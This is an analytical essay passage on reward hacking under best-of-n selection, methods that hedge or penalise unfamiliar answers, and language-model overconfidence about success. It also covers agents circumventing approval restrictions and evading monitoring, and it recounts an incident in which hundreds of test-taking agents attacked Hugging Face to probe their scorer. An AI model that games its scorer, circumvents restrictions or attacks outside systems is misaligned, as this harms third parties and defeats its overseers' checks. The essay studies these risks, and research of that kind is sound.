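Overestimating an option is a smaller problem for designers than choosing one that is bad for them. To study bad choices, researchers need to know both U, the score used for selection, and W, what the designers value. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its preference labels to serve as proxies. As they selected more strongly by a proxy, the fixed model's score for the selected outputs first rose and then fell.

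*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The paper describes the fall in W as a form of the winner's curse.

Their analysis replaces each score with its rank u, so that an answer with u = 0.95 beats 95% of the answers the model might write. All n answers rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has the density n uⁿ⁻¹ and averages n/(n + 1). The average W of the winner is then

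∫ W(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

from 0 to 1.

In one of their experiments, the proxy is right about every answer except those it ranks highest, where W falls as the score rises. A simplified version shows how little error it takes. Suppose W equals u up to 0.95, then falls in a straight line to zero at u = 1. The integral is then 19(1 − 0.95ⁿ)/(n + 1).

| Answers considered | Average rank of the winner by the proxy | Average true worth of the winner |
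|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The proxy ranks 95% of answers perfectly, but the program does best when it considers only six answers. With more than 30, it does worse than picking at random. This is because the program tends to select answers from the small region where the proxy is wrong, much as the agent with the straight-line model chose to split every invoice.

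### Is there always a single peak?

Khalaf and colleagues claim as a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative W, the average W either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. If it turns, it either rises and then falls, which they call *reward hacking*, or falls and then rises, which they call *reward grokking*. They relate these outcomes to whether W rises or falls as the score increases, both among the worst answers and among the best. With enough candidates, only the best answers matter, because nearly every winner comes from the top of the ranking.

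As stated, the theorem is too broad. Suppose

W = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ − u¹⁰⁰⁰

W is bounded and never negative. The average of uᵏ for the winner is n/(n + k), so we can calculate the average W directly. It rises to 0.55 at four answers, falls to 0.42 at about 32, rises again to 0.55 at about 250, and then falls towards zero. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

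The claim of a single peak holds if W itself rises and then falls as the proxy rank goes up, as in the table. This reasonably describes many proxies, but designers can't be sure of it in advance. They may miss a later improvement if they stop at the first decline, and a recovery in W after a decline may not continue.

### Hedging against the proxy

If W does have one peak, designers can try to stop there. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses a sample of answers with both U and W scores to find the strength of selection at which the average W stops rising. It can adjust either the number of answers or *soft best-of-n*, which picks each of the n answers with a probability proportional to e^(λu). The choice is almost random when λ is near zero, and the answer with the highest score is nearly always picked when λ is very large.

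For soft best-of-n, the best λ is the one at which W and the proxy rank are uncorrelated among the answers the method picks. If they are positively correlated, stronger selection helps. If they are negatively correlated, answers with higher scores are worth less on average, so weaker selection helps.

In the experiment with an artificial proxy, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt. Even when the proxy was wrong only about the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the right λ gave an average W about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 answers onward.

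The researchers also tested more realistic proxies, small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model, trained on human preferences, labelled the comparisons and stood in for W. In some runs the researchers corrupted 25% of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where W rose and then fell, a tuned λ let them keep the peak value even with many answers. Where the proxy conflicted with W throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

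These experiments show that a flawed goal can make strong selection harmful. However, HedgeTune needs a sample of W, which designers might get from people or from a judge too expensive to use every time, but can't get for harms they haven't thought of. The designers also control how strongly the program selects. A maximizer whose goal is U would have no reason of its own to stop early, because U keeps rising after W has peaked.

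### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to correct a reward model's scores. They assume the model is fairly accurate about typical answers and much less accurate about unusual ones, so their method, called *caution*, lowers the scores of unusual answers.

To measure how unusual an answer is, they train a second network on typical ones. It learns to predict the reward model's internal activity when the reward model processes an answer. The prediction tends to be accurate for answers like those in its training data and poor for others, so they use

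adjusted score = U − λ × (squared prediction error)

and pick the answer with the highest adjusted score. This resembles Dearnaley's penalty for noise, with unfamiliarity in place of a measured σ.

They tested caution with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on three sets of problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (other kinds of reasoning). They considered up to 512 answers per problem, and W was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the second network only on answers to problems like those in GSM8K. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

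| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues report gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K. Both are relative gains, and the second compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 answers. With 512 answers for both, the improvement is 9.6 percentage points. Each method's highest accuracy is also slightly overstated, because it is the best of several noisy measurements. The figures for 512 answers don't have this problem, since nobody chose that number after seeing the results.

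The reward model ranked one wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long and set out its reasoning in steps, but it ignored the required format. The penalty dropped it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short correct answer from 976th to first.

The penalty works only if the second network is bad at predicting the reward model's activity on unfamiliar answers. In tests, larger versions of the network predicted this activity more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they could predict it for unfamiliar answers too. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 75%.

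On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer worked better alone than in combination with the reward model's score, U. If U is misleading enough, familiarity is a better guide to W.

A payments agent with this penalty would avoid most ways around the approval rule if it had rarely used them before. It would also avoid an unusual plan that the finance department would have welcomed. But Yu and colleagues define "typical" by what the language model usually writes, without checking whether those answers are correct. If the agent's typical plans included splitting invoices, the penalty would not discourage it. And as with Dearnaley's penalty, an agent whose goal is U has a reason to drop this one.

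### Agents that expect to succeed

In these experiments, a program uses a score to choose among a language model's answers. Other researchers ask the model itself how likely it is to succeed, and its answer is closer to an agent's estimate of its own plan.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

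AI agents can greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports overconfidence in every model it tested on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

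This overconfidence is a bias that the optimizer's curse doesn't explain, because the researchers averaged the predictions over all the tasks rather than selecting the ones that looked most promising. If an agent then picks the plan with the highest estimate, selection adds to the overestimate. With three equally good plans, a bias of 3 invoices and noise with a standard deviation of 5, the agent overestimates its chosen plan by 7.2 invoices on average, 3 from the bias and 4.2 from the selection.

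The bias favours getting around a restriction if the agent is more overconfident about getting around it than about working within it. Suppose the agent knows what the ordinary plan is worth, and a shortcut gains ten invoices if it works and loses ten if it fails. If the shortcut works 22% of the time, it loses 5.6 invoices on average. An agent that believes it works 77% of the time expects to gain 5.4.

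The slightly larger gaps on harder tasks in *Blind Spots* are a reason to suspect such a difference, if getting around a restriction is usually the harder task. But the evidence is weak, because both sets of tasks are ordinary work.

### What models do with their estimates

The argument from small gains also assumes that an agent acts on any estimated advantage, however small. Barkan and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by offering each model a series of nine programming contracts, each of which paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. Over 512 such series, the model was capable of exactly half the tasks, so it would break even on average if it accepted every contract. With perfect foresight, it would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

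The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, but all of them kept predicting success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half the contracts, and its profit rose, mainly because it took fewer risks. It had hardly improved at predicting which tasks it could do.

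The models' choices were nearly consistent with their own predictions. Most models accepted a contract when their estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined it otherwise. The researchers chose each threshold to fit the choices, so some of the agreement is automatic, but it still suggests that the stated estimates influence what the models do. The poor results came mostly from bad estimates, as in the version of the small-gain argument that includes estimation errors.

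The thresholds fit the argument less well. An agent that values every dollar equally should accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, so the models were averse to risk. A small expected profit therefore wasn't always enough for them to accept a contract, although a chance of success just above a model's own threshold usually was. The instructions may explain part of this caution, since they told the models to maximize profit but also to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

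More experience with a task doesn't reliably correct the estimates. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to predict their success after every step of 499 longer software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues found that predictions made before an attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews done afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration.

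Barkan and colleagues think that overconfidence currently limits some of the danger from misaligned AI, because an agent that misjudges its abilities will often fail, and people can detect the failure. But overconfidence also leads an agent to attempt things that an agent with accurate estimates would decline. When a restriction protects against irreversible harm, these additional attempts may matter more than the lower success rate. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and the researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly.

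### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they had no legitimate way to pass. They could already produce answers that the scorer would have accepted, but they believed it would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never implemented that check, so finding a way past it would not even have helped the agents pass. Hundreds of agents shared this false belief, and exchanging messages didn't correct it. The agents with impossible tasks were comparing a possible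 pass with certain failure, so the apparent gain wasn't small, and it isn't clear that they compared numerical estimates at all. METR's account of the motives is tentative because its investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies tests whether an agent's value estimates are noisier for circumvention plans than for ordinary ones, so that claim still rests on the general arguments given earlier. As a first step, Barkan and colleagues suggest asking models how likely they are to succeed at tasks in which they try to evade monitoring.

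Researchers could do this in a simulated workplace. They would record an agent's estimate for each kind of plan, carry out both kinds many times, and compare the results with the estimates. The average error would show the bias, and the spread of the errors across plans would show the noise. They would also need to measure how much of the error the two kinds of plan share. A study of overconfidence that reports only the average error can't provide the noise or the shared error.

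Predicted success is also only part of a plan's value, since it leaves out how people respond.
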